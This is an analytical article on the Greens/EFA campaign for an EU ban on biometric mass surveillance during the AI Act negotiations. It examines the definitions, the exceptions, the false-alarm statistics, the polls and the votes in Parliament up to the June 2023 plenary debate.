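# The Greens/EFA campaign for an EU ban on biometric mass surveillance

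## Deciding what to ban

From early 2021 the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament campaigned for an EU-wide ban on biometric mass surveillance. The group brought together Green and regionalist members and, in the 2019–2024 term, members of the Pirate Party. Campaigners used "biometric mass surveillance" to mean monitoring people in public by their faces, bodies or behaviour without suspecting them individually of anything. The campaign came to focus mainly on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in which the phrase is not a legal term.

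Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate on the civil liberties committee, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green on Parliament's special committee on AI, spoke for the campaign from the start. Sergey Lagodinsky fought alongside them over the text of the law. Saskia Bricmont presented the group's research on European cities, and Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield took up the effects of surveillance on people who already face discrimination. Parliament backed a full ban on live facial recognition in public in June 2023, but the member states resisted. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December, and Article 5 lets police use the technology under conditions.

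Somebody had to define the ban before anyone could vote for it. This was hard because much the same software can open a passport gate for a willing traveller or log everyone who attends a demonstration.

### How the technology works

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their taking part, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Live identification, which the AI Act calls "real-time", happens as people pass the camera. *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states* (Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues, 2021), a study commissioned by the Greens/EFA group, describes the main steps.

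A camera films a street, and software picks out the parts of each frame that contain a face. A trained model then turns each face into a list of numbers, called a feature vector or template. Two pictures should give nearly the same numbers if, and only if, they show the same person. The system compares each passing face's template with a watchlist of templates that the police have made from photographs of people they are looking for. It gives each pair a similarity score, such as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the best score passes a threshold that the operator has chosen, the system sends an alert, often with several likely candidates. An officer then decides whether to stop the person.

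No threshold eliminates mistakes. Lowering it makes the system flag more strangers, while raising it lets more wanted people go undetected. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. That error rate is negligible when a face is compared with a single stored image. With a watchlist of 1,000 people, it produces about one false alert for every 1,000 innocent passers-by, or 100 a day in a station with 100,000 travellers. Identification is therefore much harder than a one-to-one check, because each face is compared with everyone on the list. Bad light, steep camera angles and masks increase the number of errors.

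A search for one suspect scans every passer-by, because the system cannot rule anyone out until it has made a template of their face and compared it with the suspect's. In the argument over a ban, this is a more awkward point than accuracy.

Verification, by contrast, is a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be, such as to unlock a phone, and the person normally presents their face on purpose. Retrospective identification (the AI Act's "post") uses the same one-to-many search as live identification, but on recorded material, as when a detective runs a still from last week's footage against a police database. Ragazzi and colleagues call retrospective identification the most common type of facial recognition in Europe.

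Other systems need no watchlist, and a ban that covered only systems that match faces with names would miss them. Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups, such as by ethnicity or sex, from bodily features. Emotion recognition infers feelings or intentions; advertisers have used it in billboards with cameras to see how passers-by react. Behavioural surveillance picks out movements or conduct that a system treats as suspicious, and it can work without names or even faces. Hybrid systems can use a feature vector to follow a person from one camera to the next without identifying them by name.

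### How an EU law is made

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, so the campaign aimed at it first. Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, each work out their own position on a proposal. Negotiators from both then meet the Commission behind closed doors, in a trilogue, to settle on one text, which Parliament and the Council must each approve. A vote for a ban in Parliament, however large the majority, could therefore only be an opening position in talks with governments, some of which wanted to keep the technology available to their police. Once adopted, a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state.

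### The demand and its wording

Breyer and Jakubowska (2021) set out the plan in *Why we must stop biometric surveillance in the EU* on 19 April, two days before the Commission published its draft. Ella Jakubowska worked for EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations whose Reclaim Your Face campaign was collecting signatures for a ban. Breyer said the Greens/EFA group wanted to push the Commission to propose one. He was not hopeful. Commission officials had told the group that only a small minority in a consultation favoured a ban.

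Greens/EFA wrote on its campaign page, *Fighting for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces*, "We want a ban on indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public spaces." The ban would cover cameras on the streets, at demonstrations or at events that identify people, monitor their mood or movements, or follow where they go. Face verification of any kind, such as unlocking a phone with one's face, would stay legal. The group had made the same distinction at its webinar of 26 January 2021, *Face surveillance vs Facial Authentication*, on the grounds that verification involves consent and a one-to-one comparison.

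This demand is broad, with no exceptions and no distinction between a police force and a football club. It is also imprecise. In the page's introduction, the group objects to technology that classifies people who "dress or look different", but its list of things to prohibit omits categorisation. The list also leaves unclear what should happen to ordinary recordings that someone searches later.

The word "indiscriminate" causes the most trouble. Greens/EFA's *Protecting Privacy*, written by Breyer, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak in early 2024, recalls that the group fought throughout the trilogues for a "complete ban" on live identification in public. A ban on indiscriminate surveillance may not be the same demand. On a narrow reading, indiscriminate surveillance means cameras that run all the time and look for nobody in particular. A search for one kidnapper, with a judge's permission, around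 one station for one afternoon, would then be targeted and lawful. A law that allowed only such searches would give the campaign most of what its page asked for, at least on live identification.

On a broad reading of "biometric mass surveillance", no live search is targeted, because the cameras scan everyone in a station to find a kidnapper. Ragazzi and colleagues take this view and recommend that the EU prohibit "targeted" use as well. By that standard, any exception for the police counts as a defeat for the campaign.

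The wide reading is the fairer measure of the group's own aims. It fits the list on the campaign page, which has no exception for police, and the group's immediate response to a draft with targeted exceptions. But someone who signed up because they disliked mass scanning may not have wanted to stop police from using biometrics to find a kidnapper, and the group did not tell them on the page that they were asking for that.

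### The Commission's draft of April 2021

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (European Commission, 2021), described live police use of biometric identification in public places as "prohibited in principle". But the ban was narrow, applying only if five conditions were all met, as Commission official Kilian Gross explained to national delegations that September in *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021). The system had to be used for law enforcement, identify people rather than just verify their identity, work at a distance, work live, and be used in a place open to the public.

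In Gross's examples, police would break the ban if they checked every face in a town square against their database as people walked through. They would not break it by going through selected footage to find offenders, as they did after the G20 summit in Hamburg. The Danish football club Brøndby IF, which had scanned faces outside its stadium since July 2019 to spot people barred from matches, would not break it either. Both would be high-risk systems, which the draft allowed if they met requirements such as documentation, testing and human oversight. Remote identification systems also had to log each use, and at least two people had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it.

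The Commission singled out live use because it has an immediate impact and leaves little chance to check or correct a result. An officer with a recording has time to doubt the match. Ragazzi and colleagues respond that retrospective searches can do more harm, since investigators can pool footage from many sources. Both points seem right, but they concern different harms, a wrongful stop from live use and a detailed record of someone's movements from retrospective searches.

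Even within live police use there were three groups of exceptions. The law professor Theodore Christakis and his AI-Regulation group reproduced the clauses in *Facial Recognition* (2021). Police could use live identification where strictly necessary:

- to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
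- to detect, locate, identify or prosecute someone suspected of one of 32 listed offences, if the maximum sentence in that country was at least three years.

The offences came from the list in the EU's arrest warrant rules, which includes murder, rape and terrorism, but also swindling, product piracy and helping people to enter a country without permission. This made the last exception by far the widest.

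A court or an independent administrative authority had to approve each use beforehand, although in an emergency police could start first and seek approval during or after the use. Each use also had to be limited in time, place and the people sought. Live identification would remain completely banned in any country that did not pass a law allowing exceptions.

Two examples from Gross illustrate the case for such exceptions. One was a kidnapped child. The other was credible signs of a coming terrorist attack at a football match, where police might switch on cameras at strategic points some hours before kick-off. A recording would be little use the next day in either situation. European Law Blog's *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis* (2021) described a heated debate between people who wanted a general ban and people who thought the technology had much to offer public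 security if it came with strict safeguards. The Commission took the second side, though it accepted in its preamble that live identification can create a feeling of constant surveillance and discourage people from assembling.

The Commission and the campaign therefore disagreed about whether conditions would keep surveillance exceptional. In his conversation with Jakubowska, Breyer argued that they would not, because exceptional uses soon become normal, as he thought had happened with CCTV and mobile phone tracking. These examples make the worry plausible, but they do not show that a requirement to seek a judge's approval for each search would fail in the same way.

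The draft did not ban much of what was on the campaign's list. Operators of emotion recognition and categorisation systems mainly had to tell people that the system was running, though some of these systems could also count as high-risk. The draft had no specific rule for behavioural surveillance. Software that flags someone's odd path through a car park, and keeps nothing that could identify them, would probably also have fallen outside the draft's definitions of biometric systems.

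### The group's reaction

The group responded the same day with a press release, *Commission proposal on AI good first step* (2021). Van Sparrentak called the proposal "an essential first step" but said it was too weak in crucial places. Breyer was more critical, calling the procedural requirements "a mere smokescreen" and warning that the proposal would bring facial recognition in public spaces to the whole EU.

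In their own statement, the Pirate members argued that the text created a legal basis for member states to introduce biometric mass surveillance on a broad scale (European Pirates, 2021). This is legally doubtful. EU data protection rules for police already allowed biometric identification where it was necessary and authorised by national or EU law, and the draft restricted live use further. The Commission also wrote in the preamble that it did not intend the regulation to provide a legal basis for processing personal data. The objection is stronger politically, because a government that wants live identification can point to a list of conditions approved by the EU. Greens/EFA later reported this fear, that the conditions would serve as an "instruction manual".

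### A checklist for any text

The questions below can be used to compare the draft, Parliament's position and the final law with the broad interpretation of the demand. The answers are best read together, because a law could ban live use without exception and still let police run the whole recording through the same software later.

| Question | What the group wanted | The Commission's draft, April 2021 |
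|---|---|---|
| Which actors does the ban bind? | Anyone who runs such cameras in public | Law enforcement only |
| Does it cover live or retrospective identification? | Both, although the campaign page is vague on recordings | Live only |
| Which exceptions does it allow? | None | Three groups, subject to national law and authorisation of each use |
| Does it ban categorisation? | Yes, though the page's list does not name it | No; operators must inform people, except where the law permits the system for fighting crime |
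| Does it ban emotion recognition? | Yes, in public spaces | No; operators must inform people |
| Does it ban behavioural surveillance? | Yes, in public spaces | No specific rule |

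## Gathering evidence and allies

The group had to show that biometric surveillance was already happening in Europe and that people outside its ranks wanted to stop it. Work on both began before the Commission published its draft. Digital rights organisations launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign in November 2020, Bricmont commissioned a study in February 2021, and YouGov polled ten countries that March.

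### The 2021 study

Breyer and Bricmont were the members responsible for the study that the group published on 25 October 2021 with an interactive map. Francesco Ragazzi, a political scientist at Leiden University, led the team, and his co-authors were Elif Kuskonmaz, Ildikó Plájás, Ruben van de Ven and Ben Wagner. They asked which systems were used by authorities and companies in Europe, where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and who was resisting them. They worked mainly from documents and added remote interviews for some of the case studies. For the map, they drew on French data from Technopolice, a campaigning project that also wanted a ban.

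The paper described four political positions on the technology. Some politicians, such as Christian Estrosi, the mayor of Nice, actively promoted it. The Commission, the Council and the centre-right EPP were among those who supported it with safeguards. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wanted a moratorium on live facial recognition. The Greens and a large coalition of campaign groups wanted an outright ban.

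The Greens/EFA commissioned the study to support their own campaign, which is reason for some suspicion, but several of its findings were awkward for them. Ragazzi and colleagues found only seven places that had used live facial recognition in public spaces, most of them in short pilots. They called such uses "mostly an experimental and localised application". They thought there were many more in shops and stadiums, but companies did not have to disclose them.

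Greens/EFA (2021) announced the same study as proof of an "alarming expansion of biometric mass surveillance in the EU". On its website, the group had written more modestly that governments were "beginning to experiment". For live identification, the study supports the more modest claim.

Police in 11 of the 27 member states, however, were already using facial recognition for retrospective identification, and the authors expected seven more countries to join them. (They list eight, but also include one of these, Portugal, among the countries with no such plans.) France's criminal database held 21 million people, and Hungary's civil register held 30 million face templates. Hardly anyone had yet connected live cameras to these databases, but the authors worried that governments could do so once the law allowed it.

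### Five cases

Brussels airport was the campaign's most useful case. In early 2017 the airport acquired four cameras with facial recognition software for its police. Beards, glasses and skin colour caused the software to make false matches, so the police partly disconnected it that March. The Belgian watchdog for police data learned of the system only in July 2019, from a magazine interview with the head of the federal police. When its inspectors visited the next month, the system was still making biometric snapshots of people. The police argued that a law on "smart cameras" covered this. The watchdog replied that the law allowed technical databases only for number plates, and that the snapshots counted as a database even if the system kept them for a fraction of a second.

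In Rotterdam, the Dutch justice ministry funded twelve streetlamps with cameras and microphones in one courtyard, to detect burglars by how they moved. The software tracked people's positions, and the microphones picked up two frequencies, enough to detect shouting or breaking glass but not to follow a conversation. The system recorded no characteristics specific to an individual, and lawyers could dispute whether it processed personal data. The trial ended in March 2021 without enough data to train a computer to recognise a suspicious route. The equipment stayed in place, switched off, and local police had already expressed interest in accessing the cameras.

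Rotterdam is therefore weak evidence about biometrics. It matters for the campaign's demand on behavioural surveillance, where the objection has to be that software assesses how people walk, since it does not identify them.

The city of Nice tested live facial recognition at its carnival. A court ruled against facial recognition gates at two high schools, one in Nice and one in Marseille, because pupils could not freely refuse a request from their school.

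The German chapter covers three sites. At Berlin's Südkreuz station, the federal police and the railway company ran a project with 77 cameras. In Mannheim, police installed 68 cameras from 2018 and used software to look for conspicuous behaviour. Hamburg's police searched recordings from the 2017 G20 protests and built a database of 100,000 people. Two of the projects were officially tests, and the chapter argues that repeated testing gets the public used to surveillance.

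Hungary's Dragonfly project was the largest. The government was building a centralised national system, and the authors found that its infrastructure had the capacity to support biometric mass surveillance on an unprecedented scale. They also found strikingly little public debate about the project in Hungary, where campaign groups faced heavy scrutiny and financial restrictions.

### Should a ban cover targeted and retrospective searches?

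The study's main recommendation was to ban even "targeted" identification, whether live or retrospective. At the launch, Bricmont called for a ban on "both indiscriminate and targeted" recognition, which removed some of the ambiguity in the group's campaign page.

Live facial recognition searches scan everyone in view. In a test at Berlin's Südkreuz station, cameras recorded about 26,000 people a day, while the watchlist for the first phase held photographs of 312 volunteers. Germany's federal government published details of the test in *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), a reply to questions from the left-wing party Die Linke.

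The legal problem remains even if the other faces are deleted immediately. Ragazzi and colleagues point out that the EU's Court of Justice has treated automated analysis of personal data as an interference with people's rights even when nobody initially collects the data.

But an interference can be lawful if it is justified, and the paper's recommendation goes further than its legal chapter. According to that chapter, targeted biometric surveillance may be lawful if it is strictly necessary to fight terrorism or serious crime and is subject to safeguards and review by a court or independent body. This is close to what the Commission had proposed.

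The paper also discusses a judgment in which the Court let governments order the retention of phone and internet data for a limited area. It responds that limiting cameras to one area does not make them targeted. But retaining the phone data of a whole district also affects everyone inside it, and the Court accepted that. One could still reasonably argue that faces deserve stronger protection than phone records because people cannot change them, but this is a judgment about how much intrusion a society should accept, and the case law does not settle it.

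The study is inconsistent on retrospective searches. It recommends banning them because of the risk from pooled footage, but elsewhere it says that forensic facial recognition "is not a form of remote biometric identification per se", and that in principle it should pose no risk of mass surveillance, because police search for people they already suspect. A later recommendation calls for supervision or authorisation of retrospective searches, which would be unnecessary if the EU had banned them all.

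The argument for a ban is strong for what happened in Hamburg, where police put a whole crowd's faces into a searchable database, though most of those people were presumably suspected of nothing. The study's recommendation also covers a detective who runs one still of a suspect through a police database. The argument is much weaker there, because the detective already suspects someone.

### How many alarms are false?

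The day before the Commission published its draft, Patrick Breyer issued a press release, *Majority of Respondents to European Poll and Greens/EFA Call on Commission*. In it he cited scientists for the claim that "in up to 99% of cases innocent citizens fall under suspicion". This sounds as if the software misidentifies nearly everyone, a claim that can be checked against the numbers from Südkreuz.

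The test ran from 1 August 2017 to 31 July 2018, as the Bundesministerium des Innern, the German interior ministry, wrote in *Einsatz und Rechtsgrundlage von intelligenter Videoüberwachung* (2018). Three companies' systems compared passing faces with the volunteers' photographs. In the first phase, the three systems combined recognised 76.7% of the volunteers who passed and wrongly flagged 0.67% of people, according to the police's final report, which Die Linke's members quoted.

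About 106,000 people pass through the station each day. Suppose that police had covered the whole station, and that ten of those people were on the watchlist:

- true alerts: 10 × 76.7% ≈ 8 a day;
- false alerts: 105,990 × 0.67% ≈ 710 a day;
- false share of all alerts: 710 ÷ 718 ≈ 99%.

A system that correctly ignores more than 99% of innocent passers-by can still produce Breyer's figure, because wanted people are so rare in a crowd that even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. Breyer's sentence makes it easy to miss that his 99% refers to the people the system flags, not to all travellers.

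The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on the assumptions. It would drop to about 90% if 100 wanted people passed each day instead of ten. It also depends on how the police combine the systems. In the second phase, they tried one setting in which any system could raise an alert and another in which all three had to agree. The table applies the published rates to the same 106,000 passengers and ten wanted people.

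| Setting | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined system, first phase | 8 | 710 | 99% |
| Any system can raise an alert, second phase | 8 | 360 | 98% |
| All three systems must agree, second phase | 7 | 0.2 | 3% |

The last row counts against Breyer's claim. Requiring the systems to agree cut the false alarm rate to 0.00018%, or about one false alert every five days, and they still found roughly two thirds of the volunteers. But if only one wanted person a month came through the station, about 90% of alerts would still be false.

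There is reason to doubt that a real deployment would do so well. In the second phase, the reference photographs came from the station's own cameras, so the software compared images from the same equipment. Die Linke's members objected that pictures from elsewhere would have been a better test. The government replied that it had wanted to try poorer photographs, like those police often have of suspects, and saw no reason to expect different results in practice.

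The two sides also disagreed about how an alert affects the person flagged. Breyer argued that it puts an innocent person under suspicion. The government said that an officer would check every alert by eye, and that anyone the officer ruled out would face no further consequences. But the police did not include this step in the test. At 710 false alerts a day, officers would have to dismiss one about every two minutes around the clock.

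The police still made a serious case for the technology, concluding that it could be a good aid in searches, partly because people watching monitors begin to miss details after 20 minutes. The government also said that the more sensitive setting might be worth its false alarms in an emergency, such as a search for someone who had just carried out a terrorist attack. Several hundred quick checks would be a small burden if they helped catch that person, but they are much harder to justify as a routine way of finding people wanted for lesser offences.

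Evidence from actual policing was closer to Breyer's number. The German news site Netzpolitik reported in its collection *Intelligente Videotechnik* that a system in Wales had wrongly flagged more than 2,000 people, and that the Welsh police said 92% of its matches were wrong.

Breyer also warned of racial discrimination. Ragazzi and colleagues cite a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in which commercial face analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The German interior ministry said it had found no discrimination in the Südkreuz trial. This offers little reassurance, because the police accepted any adult volunteer who regularly used the station and had not planned a full analysis of what affected the results.

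### What the public thought

Breyer's press release also presented the YouGov poll, according to which "a majority of Europeans" opposed biometric mass surveillance in public. Of the respondents who took a position, 55% were against facial recognition in public spaces. Among people aged 18 to 34, the figure was 61%.

Both figures exclude undecided respondents, and Breyer gave neither their number nor the wording of the question. The lead is small enough that opponents would be less than half of the whole sample if more than about 9% of respondents were undecided, and 44% if 20% were. The wording could matter just as much, since people might answer a question about finding a missing child differently from one about scanning crowds. The poll shows somewhat more opponents than supporters of facial recognition among those who had made up their minds, but it does not show majority support for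 a ban without exceptions.

The Commission's own consultation had a similar problem. Breyer quoted a leaked draft in which the Commission wrote that "a large majority" favoured a ban, new EU rules or guidelines, or other limits. Officials had told his group that a small minority favoured a ban. Both statements can be true, because the large majority included everyone who wanted any kind of restriction.

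### The data protection authorities

The campaign gained its most authoritative allies in June 2021, when the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the Commission's draft. The Board brings together the national data protection authorities, and the Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. Ragazzi and colleagues report that the two bodies called for a general ban on using AI to recognise human features in publicly accessible spaces "in any context". The ban would include faces, gait, voices, fingerprints, DNA and behavioural signals.

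The two bodies thought the draft's exceptions were so broad that they made the prohibition almost meaningless. They considered retrospective identification as intrusive as live identification, because it too could discourage people from speaking out or assembling. They also objected to processing many people's data to identify a few. The Supervisor had asked only for a moratorium when the draft came out in April, so its position had hardened within two months.

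The opinion was more useful to the group than another statement from campaigners because it came from the officials responsible for supervising data protection law. It was only advisory, however, and other expert bodies were more cautious. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had asked in 2019 for clear legal limits and close monitoring. The French data protection authority, itself a member of the Board, had accepted that year that some uses could be legitimate and proportionate.

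### Reclaim Your Face

Statewatch's *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* records the launch of Reclaim Your Face by digital rights groups in five European countries. Ragazzi and colleagues date the launch to May 2020, which is six months too early. EDRi led the coalition, which came to include Amnesty International, Germany's Chaos Computer Club and an association of football supporters.

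Some members won local fights. Reclaim Your Face's *Karlsruhe win against biometric mass surveillance in Germany* describes how the city dropped a plan for behaviour-analysing cameras in May 2021 after the Chaos Computer Club's local branch intervened.

Reclaim Your Face had five demands for the AI Act:

1. extend the ban to private companies as well as public authorities;
2. cover both live and retrospective identification in publicly accessible spaces;
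3. delete the exceptions;
4. stop discriminatory or manipulative forms of biometric categorisation;
5. "properly" address the risks of emotion recognition.

On identification, the coalition made the same demand as the Greens/EFA but worded it more clearly, especially on recordings. It asked for less on the other technologies. It wanted to stop only some forms of categorisation, did not explicitly ask for a ban on emotion recognition, and did not list behavioural surveillance.

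ARTICLE 19 (2022), a freedom of expression organisation, published the letter in which 53 groups put these demands to Parliament on 10 May 2022. Like Greens/EFA, the groups would have left face verification legal. They also proposed to define a system as "remote" if its cameras were placed where they could scan several people who might not know about it, even if there was a warning sign. This would have prevented operators from putting up a notice and treating everyone who walked past as a willing participant.

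The coalition's petition, a European Citizens' Initiative, needed a million signatures to oblige the Commission to respond. It had more than 50,000 in May 2021 and about 71,000 a year later, or 7% of the target.

Its organisers were more effective in Brussels, where they and the group helped each other. Breyer and Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate in the group, publicly backed the campaign, and Greens/EFA linked to the petition when it launched the study. Ragazzi and colleagues cited EDRi's position to support their main recommendation and advised the EU to support digital rights organisations and their court cases. The drawback was that the study, the petition and the group's press releases were less independent of one another than they might have looked to an undecided member of Parliament.

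Campaigners also looked for support beyond the Greens. On 15 April 2021, forty members of the European Parliament signed a letter to the Commission asking for a clear ban. They came from the Greens, the Left, the Socialists and the liberal Renew group, with a few unaffiliated members and one from the far right. A year later, organisations from Reclaim Your Face met the two members leading Parliament's work on the AI Act, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. After the meeting, Tudorache announced that he would personally propose a broader ban on remote identification in public.

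## Winning votes and negotiating the text

The forty members who wrote to the Commission on 15 April 2021 were responding to an early draft of the AI Act that had leaked to the press two days before. They objected that its ban on indiscriminate surveillance of "all natural persons" would cover no real system, because none watches everyone. The draft also exempted authorities acting for public security, which is the usual justification for mass surveillance, and it regulated biometric surveillance in public without banning it. The members asked for a clear ban on such surveillance, and for a second ban on software that guesses people's gender, sexuality, ethnicity, health or disability.

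The Commission's proposal, published six days later, did prohibit live police use in principle. The letter can hardly have caused that change in so short a time, but it may have added to the pressure.

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen (2021), replied to Breyer on 10 May. She agreed that mass surveillance could deter people from assembling, and wrote that the leak did not reflect the Commission's final position. But she thought the systems could also help visually impaired people, find missing children or counter a specific and imminent terrorist threat. The members worried that the law would create a new legal basis for surveillance, but she answered that it would add to data protection rules without replacing or weakening them.

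Her first example is a device that tells a blind person which friend is approaching. It has nothing to do with the police, but a ban on everyone's use of the technology could prohibit it, because the device also has to compare strangers' faces with a database.

### The argument over exceptions

The EPP, none of whose members had signed the letter, made the same case as von der Leyen. Its members argued it most fully in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, officially recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023). Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member, said police needed every available tool because 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. Others stressed the safeguards. Krzysztof Hetman wanted live identification only in strictly defined cases and by decision of an independent court, and Pilar del Castillo Vera wanted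 a time limit as well.

Lenaers's figure is a good argument for live identification over searching recordings the next day, because speed matters. It does not show that cameras would have found any of these children. To help within three hours, the police would need a usable photograph. They would also need cameras and software already installed in the right places, so an exception for rare emergencies is also a reason to build a permanent network.

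The campaign worried about that network. Kolaja asked members to imagine the worst politician in their country with a remote control for it. Lagodinsky pointed to Russia, where police had used facial recognition to pull people out of the metro for political reasons, and had also done so under criminal law. Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP complained that opponents brought up China whenever anyone raised a legitimate security concern, even though the debate was about exceptions in European states under the rule of law. He had a point, since a Russian court is a poor guide to how a Dutch court would handle a request. But the AI Act would apply in every member state, and the campaign was also thinking of governments such as Hungary's.

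Breyer's more practical objection was that an exception for wanted people would never lapse, because courts have always issued warrants for thousands of people. This is persuasive against the Commission's widest exception, the one for suspects, but much less so against a search for a kidnapped child, which ends when someone finds the child.

The EPP was inconsistent about which exceptions it wanted. Andreas Schwab told Lagodinsky there were only two, for missing children and terrorism. In the same debate, Geoffroy Didier, from the same group, listed a third that was less sympathetic and far broader, for catching people whose offences carried at least three years in prison.

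Breyer also said that biometric mass surveillance had never found a terrorist or prevented an attack. This proves little about Europe, because the group's own study had found few uses of live facial recognition there. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, recalled a Pentagon test in which soldiers fooled an AI system by somersaulting or hiding under cardboard boxes. But that system had failed to detect people at all, which is a different problem from matching a face.

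Error rates were only part of the campaign's case against biometric mass surveillance. Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, said at an event with campaigners that Parliament could not accept such systems even if they made no mistakes. That view means accepting that a ban will sometimes stop the police from finding a person they could have found, though the ban's supporters seldom said so.

### The resolution of October 2021

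Parliament first voted on the question in a non-binding resolution on the use of AI by police and courts. Vitanov had drafted it for the civil liberties committee, and Breyer negotiated it for Greens/EFA as shadow rapporteur. Some EPP members tabled amendments to remove the call for a ban. "We must not throw the baby out with the bathwater," said Belgian EPP member Tom Vandenkendelaere, Mangin reported in *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*.

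On the day of the debate, Breyer, Vitanov, Ernst and colleagues (2021) warned in *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* that the amendments would "set a terrible precedent" for the AI Act. The 25 signatories included Benifei, who would lead Parliament's work on that law, and two members of Renew, but again nobody from the EPP.

Parliament kept the call for a ban. Breyer put the count at 403 members against removing it, 259 for and 30 abstaining, according to Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban*. On 6 October, Parliament adopted the whole resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to the official summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). If Breyer's count is right, the call for a ban had more support than the resolution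 as a whole.

The text was also easier to support than the campaign's full demand. It asked the Commission to ban police processing of biometric data "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". Members who did not consider a search for one suspect to be mass surveillance could vote for that. According to the summary on Parltrack, a site that collects parliamentary records, Parliament asked only for a moratorium on police facial recognition in general until technical standards respected fundamental rights, and exempted its use to identify victims of crime. But it wanted a permanent ban on automated recognition of gait, voices and behavioural signals in public.

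Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021) quoted Breyer calling the vote a "breakthrough moment". The vote was not binding, but it gave the campaign a recorded majority to cite when the actual bill arrived.

### The amendments of June 2022

The civil liberties and internal market committees shared the work on the AI Act. In June 2022 their members tabled hundreds of amendments on biometrics. Breyer's included a rewrite of parts of the preamble, which explains the purpose of the law's articles. Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows his changes alongside the Commission's text.

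| Subject | The Commission's preamble | Breyer's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification | Prohibited for police "except in three exhaustively listed and narrowly defined situations" | Prohibited, with no exceptions and no limit to police |
| Retrospective identification | High-risk, with logging and human oversight | "must be prohibited" |
| Difference between the two | Different risks, so different rules | "different but equally problematic risks" |
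| Effect on people's rights | "particularly intrusive" | "particularly corrosive" |
| Warning signs at the site | Not mentioned | Identification still counts as remote |

These amendments were much clearer than the group's campaign page, which had been vague about recordings. Breyer called retrospective identification a "surveillance time machine", because investigators could use it to trace people's movements and contacts far into the past. The line about warning signs matched a proposal that 53 organisations had sent to Parliament a month earlier.

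Reclaim Your Face's *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance* put the number of members of the European Parliament who demanded a complete ban at 158, although only 24 had signed amendments for one. Some of the 24 were responsible for the AI Act on behalf of their political groups, or had tabled amendments in their group's name, so the coalition also counted the colleagues they represented.

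The coalition's larger total, 177 members in favour of a stronger ban, has the same flaw and falls to 43 without the represented colleagues. The 177 are made up of the 158, another 18 who wanted to ban only live identification, and one who wanted to delete the exceptions.

The figure of 158 supporters has some basis, because a group's negotiator speaks for more than one person. But the coalition counted its opponents individually. The EPP's two shadow rapporteurs, who both wanted a less restrictive ban, appear in the tally as two of 14 people. Counted the way supporters were, they would have represented their whole group, which had 178 members by March 2024.

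The amendments were better evidence of who held the important positions. Benifei, one of the two lead negotiators, was among the 24. Tudorache, the other, supported a full ban on live identification but not on retrospective searches. A year earlier he had thought a prohibition was the wrong approach, so the campaign had moved him a long way.

### The committee deal of May 2023

Benifei had explained his tactics at the event with campaigners described in Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*. He said that because the governments took a very different view, Parliament had to start with a comprehensive ban covering public and private operators and both live and retrospective use.

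The EPP obtained an exception allowing retrospective identification with a court's approval, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. In *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*, Pingen (2023) describes the resulting rule as a ban on retrospective identification except to prosecute serious crimes after judicial authorisation.

The Greens/EFA negotiators had given up part of what Breyer asked for, but the resulting text was still far stricter than the Commission's draft. It would have barred shopping centres from running any retrospective searches, but allowed a detective with a picture of a murder suspect to run one. Allowing police searches of this kind was a sensible concession, since the argument for a ban was weakest there.

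The committees voted by 57 to 36, with 10 abstentions, to keep the ban on live identification without exceptions, according to *AI Act*, a press release that quoted Breyer. They also voted to ban biometric categorisation, emotion recognition and databases of faces collected indiscriminately from the internet.

On 11 May they approved the whole text by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. All 11 Greens/EFA members voted in favour, including Breyer and Kolaja, as the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) shows. Four of the seven opponents came from the Left. One of them, Cornelia Ernst, was still calling for a complete ban on retrospective facial recognition in the plenary debate a month later.

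### The plenary votes of June 2023

The EPP then tried to get the full Parliament to restore the exceptions for live biometric identification. In the debate on 13 June, Lagodinsky asked Schwab whether he thought it right to turn against his own group's negotiators. Schwab replied that the EPP had also asked for a separate vote on the point in committee, and that many members well beyond his group wanted a way to use AI more quickly in cases of missing children and terrorism.

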